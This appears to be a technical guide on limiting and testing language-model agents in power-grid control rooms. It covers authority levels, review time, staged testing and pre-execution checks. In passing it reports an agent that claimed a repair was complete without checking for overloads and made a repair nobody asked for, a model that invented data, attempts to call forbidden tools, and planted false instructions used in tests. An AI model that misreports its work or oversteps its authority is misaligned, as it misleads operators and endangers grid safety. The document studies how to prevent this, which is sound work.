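By these ratings, the case for AI is much stronger in finding faults than in controlling the grid. But the ratings are the researchers' judgments on a color scale, and they warn that a use rated moderate at one company may be high at another. They based the middle column largely on ten kinds of attack on machine learning models, such as false sensor data and tampered training data. A company also has to consider what an agent's ordinary mistakes could do, such as confusing two lines with similar names.

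COGNITO analyzes nine categories of consequence and turns the result into a single score from 1 to 45. This makes projects easier to compare, but it could hide a serious risk in one category. A task that poses little risk to privacy, cost or reputation could still kill a line worker. The worst category should therefore determine the rating.

### Work out how much time there is

An error matters less if someone can undo it before it does harm. Reclosing a breaker restores power within seconds, but no command can undo an electrocution. The time available to undo an error also varies between queues, from hours for a next-day outage request to minutes for a line rating.

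Human approval can prevent harm only if

t(data) + t(agent) + t(review) + t(command) < t(harm)

where the terms on the left are the times needed to measure and solve the state of the grid, produce a proposal, review it and carry it out, and t(harm) is the time from the start of the problem until the damage is done. Suppose a SCADA update and state estimation together take 70 seconds, the agent 20 seconds, the operator two minutes and the command 5 seconds. The total is 215 seconds, a little over three and a half minutes. That is fast enough for an overloaded line that can carry the extra current for 15 minutes, and far too slow for a short circuit.

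### Consider a fixed algorithm

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, has four principles: understand AI, consider whether to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. Under the second, a company should ask whether an established technology already meets its needs before turning to a newer, more complex one.

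The guidance illustrates this with a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures. The company requires 30 days' warning, a 25% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in maintenance costs, with few false alarms. Targets like these let the company compare AI with simpler options. Without them, it could easily choose AI based on a vendor's demonstration.

A fixed algorithm is usually better when the inputs are numbers and an engineer can specify the right response in advance. Language models are more useful for free text, such as the notes in an outage request. Many tasks involve both numbers and free text, so the company can have the agent read the notes and leave the calculations to ordinary software. CISA describes a similar division in industry, where predictive models typically run close to the equipment and language models run on business networks, sometimes with data exported from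 the control system.

### Set the highest authority level

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) sets the firmest published limit. It came from a working group of control-system suppliers, including ABB, Hitachi, Honeywell and Schneider Electric, and draws on research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC. The International Society of Automation hosted the group but has not adopted the paper as its official position.

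The paper proposes a "bright line" that autonomous generative AI must not cross. It sorts control systems by the high, medium and low impact ratings in NERC's security standards. In high-impact systems, generative AI may guide the operator, but a person acting as "command broker" must decide every action. Conventional machine learning may act alone, because the group considers it deterministic enough to test. The paper draws its line between high and medium impact but requires a command broker for generative AI at both levels. A generative assistant may take limited actions by itself only in low-impact systems.

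CISA takes a less absolute position, advising companies to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. EPRI plans four categories, from advisory systems to "exceptional autonomous use", with safeguards that get stronger as the consequences and the system's access grow. The limits below for language-model agents combine these ideas with the earlier steps.

| Worst credible consequence | Highest level | Condition |
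|---|---|---|
| Wasted staff time or a small cost | Act | Staff can correct the output afterwards |
| A wrong record or study | Veto | Someone has time to correct it before it affects equipment |
| A local outage or overloaded equipment | Propose | The operator has time to check every proposal |
| Injury, or an outage that spreads | Propose | A second qualified person checks before anything runs |

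If the condition doesn't hold, the limit drops by one level, for example from "propose" to "display". The exact boundaries are a matter of judgment, and a company with good test evidence could defend different ones. The limit is a maximum, so an agent that only needs to display information for its task should have no authority beyond that.

Stewart and colleagues recommend adding autonomy in stages. The agent first runs beside the staff without affecting their decisions, then makes recommendations for approval, and finally acts alone on specific functions once it meets a target such as 99% correct recommendations. But at that rate, an agent that makes 500 recommendations a day would get five wrong. This might be acceptable for report summaries, but not for switching steps. A good record can justify moving an agent up to its limit, but not raising the limit, because a successful pilot doesn't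 change the worst credible consequence.

The company should also decide in advance when to take authority away from the agent. CISA recommends setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems if the AI's performance or safety falls too low.

### Summarizing alarms

An agent that writes a short summary beside the alarm list might leave out the most important overload, and a busy operator might not look further. The worst credible consequence is an outage. A late summary can also mislead, because during an alarm flood the grid may have changed since the agent read the list. If the summary is missing, operators go back to the full list, which works only if they still practice using it.

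Fixed rules can group alarms by substation and combine repeats, so the company should try those first. The agent mainly helps by explaining in words what a group of alarms probably means. According to the table, the company could let the agent propose actions, but summarizing alarms requires only the display level.

The full alarm list should stay on the screen, and the agent should have no permission to acknowledge, hide or reorder alarms. Hiding one would be a decision that nobody approved. CISA warns that alarm errors from AI can distract operators and lead to further mistakes, so a summary that is often wrong may be worse than no summary.

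### Drafting a switching order

Before planned maintenance, an agent could read the outage request, the network diagram and past switching orders, then draft a new order. If the draft names the wrong breaker or leaves out a ground connection, someone could energize a line that a crew is touching. A late or missing draft does much less harm, since staff can write the order themselves or postpone the work.

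Operators may have days to find a mistake before switching begins, but no time afterwards. Conventional software can generate many routine switching sequences from the network model and check any sequence against fixed rules. An agent is more useful for finding similar past orders and reading the special conditions in a request.

The limit is "propose" if accepting the agent's draft order sends it to a second qualified person for review. If accepting it puts the order straight into the list for execution, the limit drops to "display". Stewart and colleagues point out that utilities still manually verify steps such as lockout and tagout, in which workers lock equipment off and label it before they touch it. An agent's draft should not replace those checks.

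The limit can change with the circumstances even when the agent and the software stay the same. In an emergency, an operator may have ten minutes to relieve an overload and no colleague free to review the order. Without that second check, the agent should only display its suggestion.

### Shedding load

Load shedding means cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. If a company expects a shortage in an hour, its operators can plan rotating outages. An agent could propose which neighborhoods to disconnect and compare the list with hospital locations. The agent should only be allowed to propose the list, because a wrong one could cut off a hospital or disconnect too few customers, and two people have time to check it.

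When several power plants fail suddenly, frequency can fall so fast that relays have to disconnect blocks of customers at preset frequencies, without waiting for an operator. A fixed algorithm already does this job, and an agent's recommendation to an operator would come too late to help. The agent should instead work offline, helping engineers study the relay settings.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how little time there can be. The expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published a timeline of the blackout in its factual report that October.

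| Local time | Event | Time left before collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 and 12:19 | Two periods of oscillation begin | About 30 and 14 minutes |
| 12:32:57 | Generation trips near Granada | 27 seconds |
| 12:33:16 | More generation trips near Badajoz | 8 seconds |
| 12:33:19 | The two countries start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | 5 seconds |
| 12:33:24 | Both power systems have collapsed | 0 |

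No operator could have reviewed a proposal in the last 27 seconds. Letting an agent act alone would not have solved this, because its data would have arrived too slowly. At the speeds Choi and colleagues report for American control rooms, one run of the state estimator can take longer than the whole collapse, and SCADA would have updated only about once or twice in the last 8 seconds. Only local protection and other fast controls work on that timescale.

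Operators did have time to act in the half hour before the blackout. They reduced exports to France and switched lines back in, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. An agent might have helped them study that trade-off while leaving the decision to them, although nobody can know whether this would have prevented the blackout.

Fast automation helps only if engineers have designed it for the problem at hand. Automatic load shedding operated in the final seconds, but the system still collapsed. High voltage was driving the failure, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power.

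### The dispute over autonomy

*EPRI's new program aims to strengthen grid resilience*, from the American Nuclear Society, reports that EPRI took the Iberian blackout as a sign that traditional monitoring and control can't always keep up. ERCOT argues more modestly that machine learning can help operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments.

Stewart and colleagues go further, arguing that the grid is becoming too complex for people to manage unaided, partly because data centers' demand follows computing work instead of the weather or the time of day. Overworked operators misread complex situations, and manual analysis may take too long. On this view, a company that refuses AI is also taking a risk, even if nobody records the resulting delays as AI failures.

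A need for speed supports more automation, but not language-model agents in particular. Relays already act in the fastest cases, and today's agents are too slow to replace them. Stewart and colleagues also rate the consequence of doing without autonomous grid control as only moderate. They cite a RAND study which found that decisions can conflict when some grid operators have AI assistance and others don't, so a partial rollout could add complexity.

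The strongest argument for automation is that fixed schemes respond only to events that engineers foresaw, and a fast-changing grid will produce others. Handling those events may still not require an agent with execution authority. An agent could search for dangerous conditions in simulations and propose new relay settings, which engineers would test before a relay used them. It is unclear whether engineers could keep up with the changing grid.

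The CISA guidance supports keeping language models out of control functions. It concludes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, where safety means preventing physical harm. Its reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. According to the suppliers' paper, a generative model can also produce different outputs from the same input, and current methods can't give firm assurance about systems this complex.

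The suppliers' paper also includes a fictional example that counts against relying on a rule like its own. An operator called Jim sets the power limit for an electric-vehicle charging station on the advice of an AI assistant, which relies on a machine learning forecast. The forecast is wrong, and the overloaded feeder disconnects. Jim is the command broker, and the forecast comes from the kind of model that the bright line would allow to act alone. A deterministic model can give the same wrong answer every time, and a person can approve it. According to the paper, software checks against live SCADA data could have prevented the failure.

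Experience at nuclear plants is another argument against a permanent ban. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* recounts how plants replaced safety-related circuit boards with software well over 20,000 lines long, the length some engineers consider the limit for formal proof. Regulators approved the changes after plants offered performance testing instead. Language models could in principle be given a role in the same way, but only with comparable evidence from tests. So far, the public evidence on control-room agents comes mostly from simulations, standard grid models and vendors' reports, none of which justifies letting an agent command transmission equipment alone. The case against using agents for advice is much weaker, provided that operators have time to check it.

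## Testing an agent before connection and after each change

A company that lets an agent propose actions needs to know how often the proposals are wrong, because operators won't catch every bad one. It can test the agent in four stages, each closer to the live grid than the last: on past events, on rare emergencies in a simulator, on live data with the output withheld from operators and equipment (shadow mode), and on live data with the output displayed to operators. Before the first stage, the company should write down what counts as a failure and which results would stop the project, because after months of work it becomes tempting to explain away a bad result.

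### What to count as a failure

Invented data is the most obvious failure. Mylonas and colleagues tested their assistant for the Greek transmission network with some questions about periods that had no measurements. The language model made up values in all 30 of those runs when the controlling software was switched off. When the software was on, every number in an answer came from a database, a simulation or the user's request.

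Some of those answers still gave a real number that didn't answer the user's question. In 11 of 310 routine runs, the assistant picked the wrong source, date, hour or count, for example by reading the solar forecast when the user asked about wind. A test that only checks where a number came from would pass all 11 runs.

Wrong units can produce a much larger error. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) describes an agent that reported a fault current a thousand times too small, as would happen if it confused amperes with kiloamperes. An engineer who relied on that figure might choose a breaker that can't interrupt a short circuit.

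A fix can also satisfy every limit and still leave the grid insecure. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 MW, and one carries 110 MW while the other carries 70 MW. An agent adjusts a transformer that steers power between them, and each line now carries 90 MW. Neither line is overloaded, but the loss of either would put about 180 MW on the other. A test that checks only present flows would count this as a success, so the test has to rerun the N-1 study after every proposed fix.

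An agent may also report an incomplete repair as done. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, July 2026) includes a sample run of its GridDebugAgent. The user asks the agent to disconnect a line and report any voltage violations or overloads. The agent finds two high voltages, lowers the voltage settings of two generators, and reports that it has repaired the network. The printed run shows no check for overloads, and the user had not asked for a repair. A scorer should record both the missing check and the unrequested repair as failures, although the tutorial presents the run as a success.

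The most dangerous of these errors is to treat an unsafe condition as safe. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "false-safe" conclusion and measures it as the share of dangerous cases missing from the list that the agent submits and supports with calculations. The paper's experiment had 52 dangerous cases but let an agent list only 20, so even a perfect agent would have missed 62% of them. A company that uses this measure should let the agent list every case it considers dangerous.

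### What the published experiments found

Most published tests use small standard networks. Engineers measure a network's size in buses, the nodes where lines, plants and customers connect. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) had agents correct overloads and out-of-range voltages on networks of up to 69 buses. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents analyze the seconds after a disturbance. The table compares their results with those of the other main experiments.

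| Experiment | Language models | Task | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Grid-Agent* | GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 families | Clear all violations on three test networks | 44% to 100%, depending on the model | None with conventional software |
| GridDebugAgent, from Rojas and colleagues | GPT-4o | Repair 39 failures on 14-, 30- and 57-bus networks | 17 of 39 | Same model with one attempt and no simulator: 3 of 39 |
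| Greek control-room assistant, from Mylonas and colleagues | Mistral-Nemo 12B, gpt-oss 20B, Qwen2.5 32B, Command-R 35B | Answer 62 routine requests | 87% to 92% | Program with fixed rules and no language model: 77% |
| *PowerAgentBench-SS* | GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5, Mistral-Nemo 12B, Command-R 35B | Find the 20 worst double outages on a 39-bus network | GPT-5.5 found 30%, the others 8% or less | Simple ranking by line loading: 52% |
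| *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, first task | Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Correct a faulty model of a solar plant | 9 or 10 of 10 runs | None |
| *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, second task | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, and three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) | Find the worst 3 of 10 short circuits and test remedies | 0 to 10 of 10 runs | None |

In *Grid-Agent*, the four larger models got perfect scores, while GPT-4.1 nano solved 44% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 63%. The experiment used seven named scenarios and let the models place a battery at a chosen bus, which no operator can do during an emergency. The results show that some language models do this task better than others. *Grid-Agent* leaves a comparison with conventional optimization software to future work, so its results can't show that an agent does the task better than the software a control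 room already has.

GridDebugAgent's success rate fell as the network grew. It repaired 8 of 13 failures on the 14-bus network, 6 of 13 on the 30-bus network and 3 of 13 on the 57-bus network. Rojas and colleagues counted a repair only if a fresh power flow calculation showed no violations, regardless of what the agent claimed. This scoring method is sound, but it doesn't include an N-1 study.

GPT-4o dates from 2024. Rojas and colleagues tested newer models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5), but only on calculating and reporting power flows. These models still needed a solver. Their results for a 118-bus network were wrong by an average of 54 to 99 MW per line without one and by less than 0.003 MW with one.

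The double-outage experiment is the most useful comparison because a simple rule beat the language models. The network has 46 lines and transformers, which make 1,035 possible pairs. Each agent could run an exact calculation for only 80 pairs and then had to submit the 20 it considered worst. A script that ranked pairs by the existing load on their lines found 52% of the true worst 20. GPT-5.5 averaged 30%, and its results varied widely among the eight versions of the case. Random selection found 8%. Command-R, one of the smaller models, ran calculations for 13% of the worst pairs but was credited with only 2% because it usually failed to submit its list. The language models had a tool for reducing the danger they found, but none of them tried to do so.

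This result also has limits. The scoring software calculated all 1,035 pairs, and a company could do the same for a network this small. The experiment used a simplified power flow that leaves out voltage, so it could not have tested for a failure like the Iberian blackout.

Agents did much better in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, which set out the steps in advance. In the first task, an agent could change only four controller settings and had five attempts to make the plant model pass eight tests. In the second task, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, Haiku 4.5 in seven and the small Qwen model in none. The five successful models typically took 6 to 12 minutes, which is fast for an engineering study but too slow for many real-time decisions. They were also too optimistic about one of the worst short circuits, estimating that voltage would fall to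 between 68% and 72% of normal when it fell to 66% in the simulation.

Small self-contained problems are now easy for the best agents. Trashchenkov gave three agents 41 types of task across power engineering, such as calculating fault currents and scheduling batteries. GPT-5.5, running in the coding agent Codex, produced a valid solution to 40 of the 41 public cases and to all 41 newly generated ones. But these cases had only a few buses and required no professional grid software. *PowerBench* (2026), which uses synthetic data, suggests that agents do worse as problems get larger. Frontier models did reasonably well on tasks involving one device but struggled with those involving several, and they often failed even after retrieving the evidence they needed.

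A model's score also depends on the software around it. In Trashchenkov's tests, the open model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.78 out of 1 in one agent program and 0.44 in another. A vendor's benchmark score for a language model is therefore weak evidence of how well the vendor's product will perform, because the product runs the model in different software.

The newest models named in these experiments are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and developers have since released stronger ones. These might do better on the repair and double-outage tasks, but a buyer shouldn't assume so without testing them on its own network.

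### Replay of past events

In a replay, the company feeds the agent recorded data from a past event and compares its output with what engineers now know. Outage requests suit this test because a company has thousands of old ones and a record of the errors its reviewers caught. The agent must see only the data that was available at each moment. If a breaker position was wrong in the live data and someone corrected it an hour later, replaying the corrected value makes the test too easy.

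The test will also be too easy if the language model's training data included accounts of the event. Rojas and colleagues randomly changed the loads and generator settings in their power flow tests because the standard cases were probably in the training data. Trashchenkov generates new cases from a secret random number, so that anyone can inspect the method without learning the answers. A company replaying a well-known blackout should change the names, times and power flows for the same reason. It should also store the answers where the agent can't reach them, since an agent with access to the test computer's files could look them up.

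The reference answers used to score an agent may be wrong. In one of Trashchenkov's cases, all three agents correctly identified the faulted section of line, but the scoring program marked them wrong because it modeled fault indicators incorrectly. The program's self-checks missed the error because the reference answers came from the same code. Trashchenkov recommends that when every agent fails a task in the same way, someone should inspect the task before blaming the agents. The equivalent risk in a control room is treating whatever the operator did on the day as the correct answer.

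Replay can't show what would have happened if the agent had been in charge, because the recording reflects the operator's actions. If the agent would have opened a different breaker, the data recorded after that point no longer applies. The project should stop at this stage if the agent misses dangerous conditions that existing software or a simple rule catches from the same data, because the agent would add risk without giving the control room anything it lacks.

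### A simulator with rare emergencies

A simulator calculates how the grid responds to the agent's proposals, so a test can continue after the first action. The company can also use it to simulate conditions the company has never experienced. A good set of scenarios combines grid failures with data failures, such as a storm that trips three lines while a substation stops reporting. In the Greek experiment, Mylonas and colleagues fed their assistant corrupted measurements, shut down the services it relied on and planted false instructions in equipment descriptions.

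Scenarios should also show where the agent stops being reliable. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend an approach from car safety, in which engineers define the conditions a system is built to handle, detect when it has left them, and switch to a safe fallback. For a grid agent, those conditions might include a maximum number of lines out of service and a maximum share of missing measurements. The company can then test just inside and just outside each limit, and check that the agent stops making proposals once a limit is exceeded.

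Many companies could test an agent on the simulators they already use to train operators. The Department of Energy's laboratories may offer other options, such as the simulated control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). RAND, a policy research institute, wants regulators to set up "sandboxes" where companies can test AI before connecting it to the grid. A simulator can't test an agent on an emergency that nobody thought to include, and its model of the grid is always simpler than the real grid.

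A simulation of one company can miss problems that arise between companies. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid, increasing the number of operators with AI. Performance held up at first but began to slip once a "critical mass" of operators had AI. Those operators chose from a much wider range of actions, and operators without AI struggled to understand and respond to their unexpected moves.

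The finding comes from a working paper, and RAND's summary of it doesn't report how large the drop was, at what share of operators it began, or whether the simulated AI resembled a language-model agent. But the mechanism is plausible, and a company that tests its agent against neighbors who behave as they always have would never see it. Neighboring companies could look for it in a joint exercise, perhaps run by their reliability coordinator, with agents in some of the control rooms but not others.

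If the agent wrongly judges a credible emergency to be safe in the simulator, the project should stop at least until engineers have found and fixed the cause. It should also stop if an action beyond the agent's authority gets past the software meant to block it. Blocked attempts are less serious and may be fairly common. In 590 runs, the Greek assistant's language model tried to call a forbidden tool 15 times, always in tests designed to provoke such calls, and the software blocked every one.

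### Shadow mode

Shadow mode tests the agent on the data it will receive in service, including readings from drifting sensors, late updates and abbreviations in local staff's notes. It also shows how long the agent takes to respond at busy times. Reviewers compare each recommendation with the operator's decision, and an engineer examines the disagreements. Engineers should also check a sample of the cases where the two agree, because the agent and the operator may have relied on the same incorrect record of a breaker's position.

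The company first has to make sure the agent's shadow test cannot affect the grid. If the agent's output goes into a table that dispatch software reads, the test is already affecting power plants. The safest arrangement is to give the agent a read-only copy of the data and an account that can write only to the test log.

Nobody acts on the agent's recommendations in shadow mode, so it can't show whether an untried recommendation would have worked, though engineers can run it in the simulator afterwards. Shadow mode also can't show how operators would respond. The project should stop if the agent exceeds the error limit set in advance, or if its recommendations regularly arrive too late to be checked.

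### How many clean trials are enough

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If an agent fails with probability p each time, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the agent could still be failing about 1% of the time. At 30 recommendations an hour, or 720 a day, that would be up to about 7 errors a day. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show it. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 in total.

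At 720 recommendations a day, an agent would need about six weeks in shadow mode to complete 30,000 trials. An engineer who spent two minutes checking each one would need 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Software can check some recommendations automatically, for example by running a power flow, but someone still has to judge the rest.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks five times each and found no violation of their safety rules in 590 runs. If all 590 runs were independent, the violation rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. If repeating a task adds no information, only 118 trials count and the rate could be as high as about 2.5%. Mylonas and colleagues warn that the repeated tasks aren't independent samples of live operation, and the 118 requests had only 87 distinct wordings. The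 small benchmarks support even weaker conclusions, since ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

An average failure rate can hide failures in emergencies, when reliability matters most. If one hour in every thousand is an emergency, six weeks of shadow mode includes about one such hour, with 30 recommendations. Even if all 30,000 trials are clean, the failure rate during emergencies could still be as high as 10%. Extending shadow mode would add emergency data slowly, so most of the evidence about emergencies has to come from the simulator, and the company should report it separately.

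### Display to operators

In the last stage, the agent runs at the display level. This shows whether operators understand its recommendations, whether it saves them time and whether it distracts them from something more important. This stage is a poor test of rare errors, because an operator who doesn't notice that a recommendation is wrong won't report it.

The company can plant errors, though only in the training simulator, and measure how many of them operators overlook. Mylonas and colleagues plan to compare operators working with and without the Greek assistant and record whether they notice answers drawn from the wrong source. The section "What human approval catches and what it misses" covers how often operators catch a machine's mistakes.

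If operators make slower or worse decisions with the agent than without it, the company should stop the project, even if the agent passed every earlier stage. A company that wants to move the agent up to "propose" should also test the approval software, including what happens when a proposal expires.

### Why a change means testing again

Test results apply only to the combination of language model, prompt, tools and grid tested. Zhang and colleagues note that updates to hosted models, which companies access over the internet, can change an agent's actions even when the task stays the same. The vendor may update the model without telling its customers. A company should therefore require a fixed model version in its contract, or run the model on its own computers, and keep the old version so it can switch back.

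A newer or larger model can make an agent worse. In the Greek experiment, the smallest of the four models had the highest success rate, with 92% on routine requests compared with 89% for the largest. The researchers had developed the prompt with the smallest model, and they attribute the differences partly to how well each model suited the prompt. Replacing the model without revising the prompt could therefore lower the agent's performance.

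Changes to tools can matter just as much. When Mylonas and colleagues gave their assistant raw results instead of short summaries, keeping the model and tasks the same, the number of answers that broke its rules for quoting numbers rose from 2 to 60 out of 132. A software update that adds columns to a table could have a similar effect. Some settings also matter, such as temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words. As the researchers raised it from 0 to 0.7, correct tool choices fell from 120 to 114 out of 124. That drop is small enough to be partly chance, so a company should run the same cases before and after a change and examine each case whose result changed.

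A new line, substation or power plant changes the problem the agent has to solve. GridDebugAgent's repair rate fell on larger networks, so an agent tested on one network may not work on a larger one. Even a long maintenance outage can put the grid into a state that no test covered. After a change to the grid, the company should generate new simulator cases from the updated network model, because the answers to the old cases may no longer be correct.

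After a small change, such as a corrected spelling in a prompt, rerunning the replay and simulator cases may be enough. A new model version should go through shadow mode again, and the count of clean trials should return to zero, since earlier trials tested a different system. Restarting the count makes very low failure rates hard to demonstrate. If the vendor changes the model every month and the company needs six weeks to collect 30,000 trials, it will never finish. NERC's CIP-010 standard has rules for configuration changes to covered systems, but meeting them wouldn't show that an agent still gives good advice.

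Performance can also drift when nobody has knowingly changed anything. The company can detect this by running a fixed set of cases every week and tracking a few measures from live use:

- the share of tool calls that fail or that software rejects;
- the share of answers in the wrong format, which rose from 0.4% to 3.4% in the temperature test;
- how often a fresh power flow calculation contradicts the agent;
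- how often the grid or its data fall outside the conditions tested;
- the share of recommendations that operators reject.

The rejection rate may fall because the agent has improved or because operators have stopped checking. The weekly cases help distinguish the two, since their correct answers are already known. If rejections have halved but the agent's score on these cases hasn't improved, the company should look at what its operators are doing.

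## Engineering checks between a proposal and the equipment

Even an agent that did well in every test will sometimes propose something dangerous, so a company needs pre-execution checks, which are fixed software tests, separate from the agent, that each proposed action must pass before anything carries it out. The first six checks below test whether an action is allowed and safe, roughly in order of the resources they need. The last two test whether the right device carried it out.

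| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Valid command and target | A missing field, or a breaker that doesn't exist | A well-written command for the wrong breaker |
| Permitted equipment list | A command to equipment outside the agent's task | A harmful command to equipment on the list |
| Limits on size and rate | A 500 MW change where 20 MW is normal | A harmful change within the limits |
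| Interlocks | Grounding a live line | Trouble elsewhere on the grid |
| Power-flow study | An overload as soon as the action takes effect | An overload after the next failure |
| N-1 study | An overload after the next failure | Wrong data, and failures missing from its list |
| Select before operate | A garbled message, or the wrong device answering | A bad decision addressed to the right device |
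| Confirmation from measurements | A breaker that didn't move, or an unexpected change in flow | Harm that has already happened |

### How the checks work

The first check compares a proposal with a fixed list of commands and the fields each one needs. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) allows four commands: change a generator's output, open a line or transformer, disconnect some load, or do nothing. In Rafy's simulation of a 14-bus network, a random program stood in for a misled agent and made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials. The format check let all 421 through because every one was a properly written command. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases in the agent's instructions let 210 through, and a check that calculated the resulting power flows let none through. The last result shows only that the software works as designed, since Rafy used the same network model for that check and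 for deciding which proposals were unsafe.

Limits on the size and rate of changes need to cap the total change as well as each step. An agent that may change a plant's output by 20 MW every five minutes can move it by 240 MW in an hour. These limits are useful for conventional software too. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes a company whose AGC sent invalid targets to its power plants after an error in a routine model update. A cap enforced at the plant could stop such a target if it were far from the plant's current output.

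Interlocks act on local signals, often inside the substation, and a false signal can defeat them. One type, the sync-check relay, allows a breaker to close only if the voltages on its two sides match. In another case in the guide, staff wired in a signal from a nearby line to work around a failing voltage sensor. The signal falsely indicated matching voltages, and the relays closed breakers onto a short circuit several times in quick succession. Three healthy line terminals tripped as well.

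A power-flow study can test an action only if its model contains the device the action would operate. Many planning models treat each substation as a single point and leave out the breakers inside it. Breaker 204 at the Elm substation, which joins the two halves of the busbar, doesn't exist in such a model, so the study can't show what opening it would do. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) describes a European case in which the loss of a similar breaker split a substation in two. Several lines overloaded, and the grid separated into two islands within 20 seconds. Engineers knew such a failure was possible, but studies that use the simpler model leave it out.

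The N-1 study must be done for the time of the switching as well as the place. The *Interim Report* (2006) on the disturbance of 4 November 2006, by UCTE, then the association of continental European grid operators, found that the German operator E.ON Netz had moved the opening of a 380 kV line to an earlier time without properly preparing and checking the new plan. E.ON Netz also paid no specific attention to the different protection settings at the two ends of another, heavily loaded line. An agent's proposal can also become outdated between approval and execution, so the software should repeat the studies just before it sends the command.

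If software sends both select-before-operate messages automatically, the confirmation shows only that the RTU received the right name. The confirmation is more useful if the software also compares it with the approved proposal.

After the equipment operates, the software should compare the new measurements with the study's prediction. If the breaker's status is open but power still flows through it, either the breaker or the data is faulty, and the agent should make no further proposals until someone finds out which. *Grid-Agent*, by Zhang and colleagues, automatically reverses any plan that fails to improve the grid, but it does this in a simulation, where the previous state can always be restored. On a real grid, the voltages on the two sides of an open breaker may have drifted too far apart for it to close again.

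Rafy's guarantee holds only if every command passes through the check. Running a check at the substation is one way to cover commands that skip the queue. *Securing Substations through Command* discusses schemes in which a substation simulates the power flow before it executes a remote command, to stop mistakes and malfunctions as well as attacks. A breaker-control patent, *Secured control of circuit breakers in a digital substation*, covers a device that blocks a command if the network's predicted state exceeds its limits.

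### An example with three lines

Three identical parallel lines, each rated at 200 MW, are an area's only connection to the rest of the grid. They carry 360 MW in total, or 120 MW each. An agent proposes opening one of them for maintenance.

The proposal names a real line on the permitted list, and no interlock forbids the operation. With that line open, the other two would carry 180 MW each, or 90% of their rating, so the proposal passes the power-flow study. The N-1 study then simulates the loss of one more line. The last line would have to carry all 360 MW, or 180% of its rating, so the proposal fails.

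For n identical lines in service, each with rating R, the total flow P is secure against the loss of one line if

P ≤ (n − 1) · R

Three lines in service can securely carry up to 400 MW, so the present flow of 360 MW is within the limit. Opening one line removes a third of the equipment but halves the limit to 200 MW.

Now suppose the data froze at 3 a.m., when the lines carried 190 MW in total. The N-1 study calculates that the last line would carry 190 MW, or 95% of its rating, and the proposal passes. The real flow is still 360 MW, so if the company opens the line and another one trips, the last line will carry nearly twice what the study predicted.

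Even with correct data, the check can fail if the software studies each proposal separately. Suppose the flow really is 190 MW, and two agents each propose opening a different line. Each proposal passes on its own, but together they leave the area on one line with no backup. The software has to handle proposals one at a time and include every approved action in the next study. Cassiadoro and colleagues report that some companies already simulate switching orders beforehand. They suggest tools that would simulate all the orders due in a period, in the planned sequence and out of it.

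### Checks need independent data

Frozen data has misled control room operators. In a case that NERC summarizes, a software fault after a model update let a state estimator keep solving with power readings that had stopped updating. State estimation can discard one meter's reading if it is inconsistent with the rest, but readings that freeze together remain consistent with one another. Timestamps can reveal the problem if the meter or RTU sets them. If SCADA instead stamps each value when it reads it from a database, a frozen value gets a new timestamp every time. ReliabilityFirst (2023), a regional body that works with NERC, asks companies how they identify stale data and when they would stop relying on their state estimator.

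A second source can catch the frozen reading in the three-line example. Suppose meters inside the area show that customers are using 500 MW and local plants are producing 140 MW. The lines must be bringing in the other 360 MW, apart from small losses. A reading of 190 MW can't be right, and the software should reject the proposal without identifying which meter failed. This works only if the area's meters report through different equipment from the line meters.

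Adding more checks does much less good if they all use the same data. Suppose two checks each miss a share of the unsafe proposals, a and b, and that a further share s comes from a data error that fools both. The share that gets through is

s + (1 − s) · a · b

Suppose both checks miss 5% of unsafe proposals because they rely on the same data, and each independently misses 10% of the rest. About 6% of unsafe proposals then get through. Cutting the second check's independent miss rate to 1% lowers the total only to 5.1%. The company would do better to reduce the shared misses by giving the second check its own data.

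*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measured this effect in a simulated distribution network with 26 solar plants. The requests were to raise solar output, which raises the voltage nearby, and nearly all of them would have brought the voltage close to the legal limit. A power-flow check with a test for bad measurements approved 3% of the unsafe requests when the data was correct, but 95% when the solar plants' reports contained false data. Asking the plants for a second reading hardly helped, because it came from the same source. A check that also used four customer meters, which reported through a separate channel, approved 3%.

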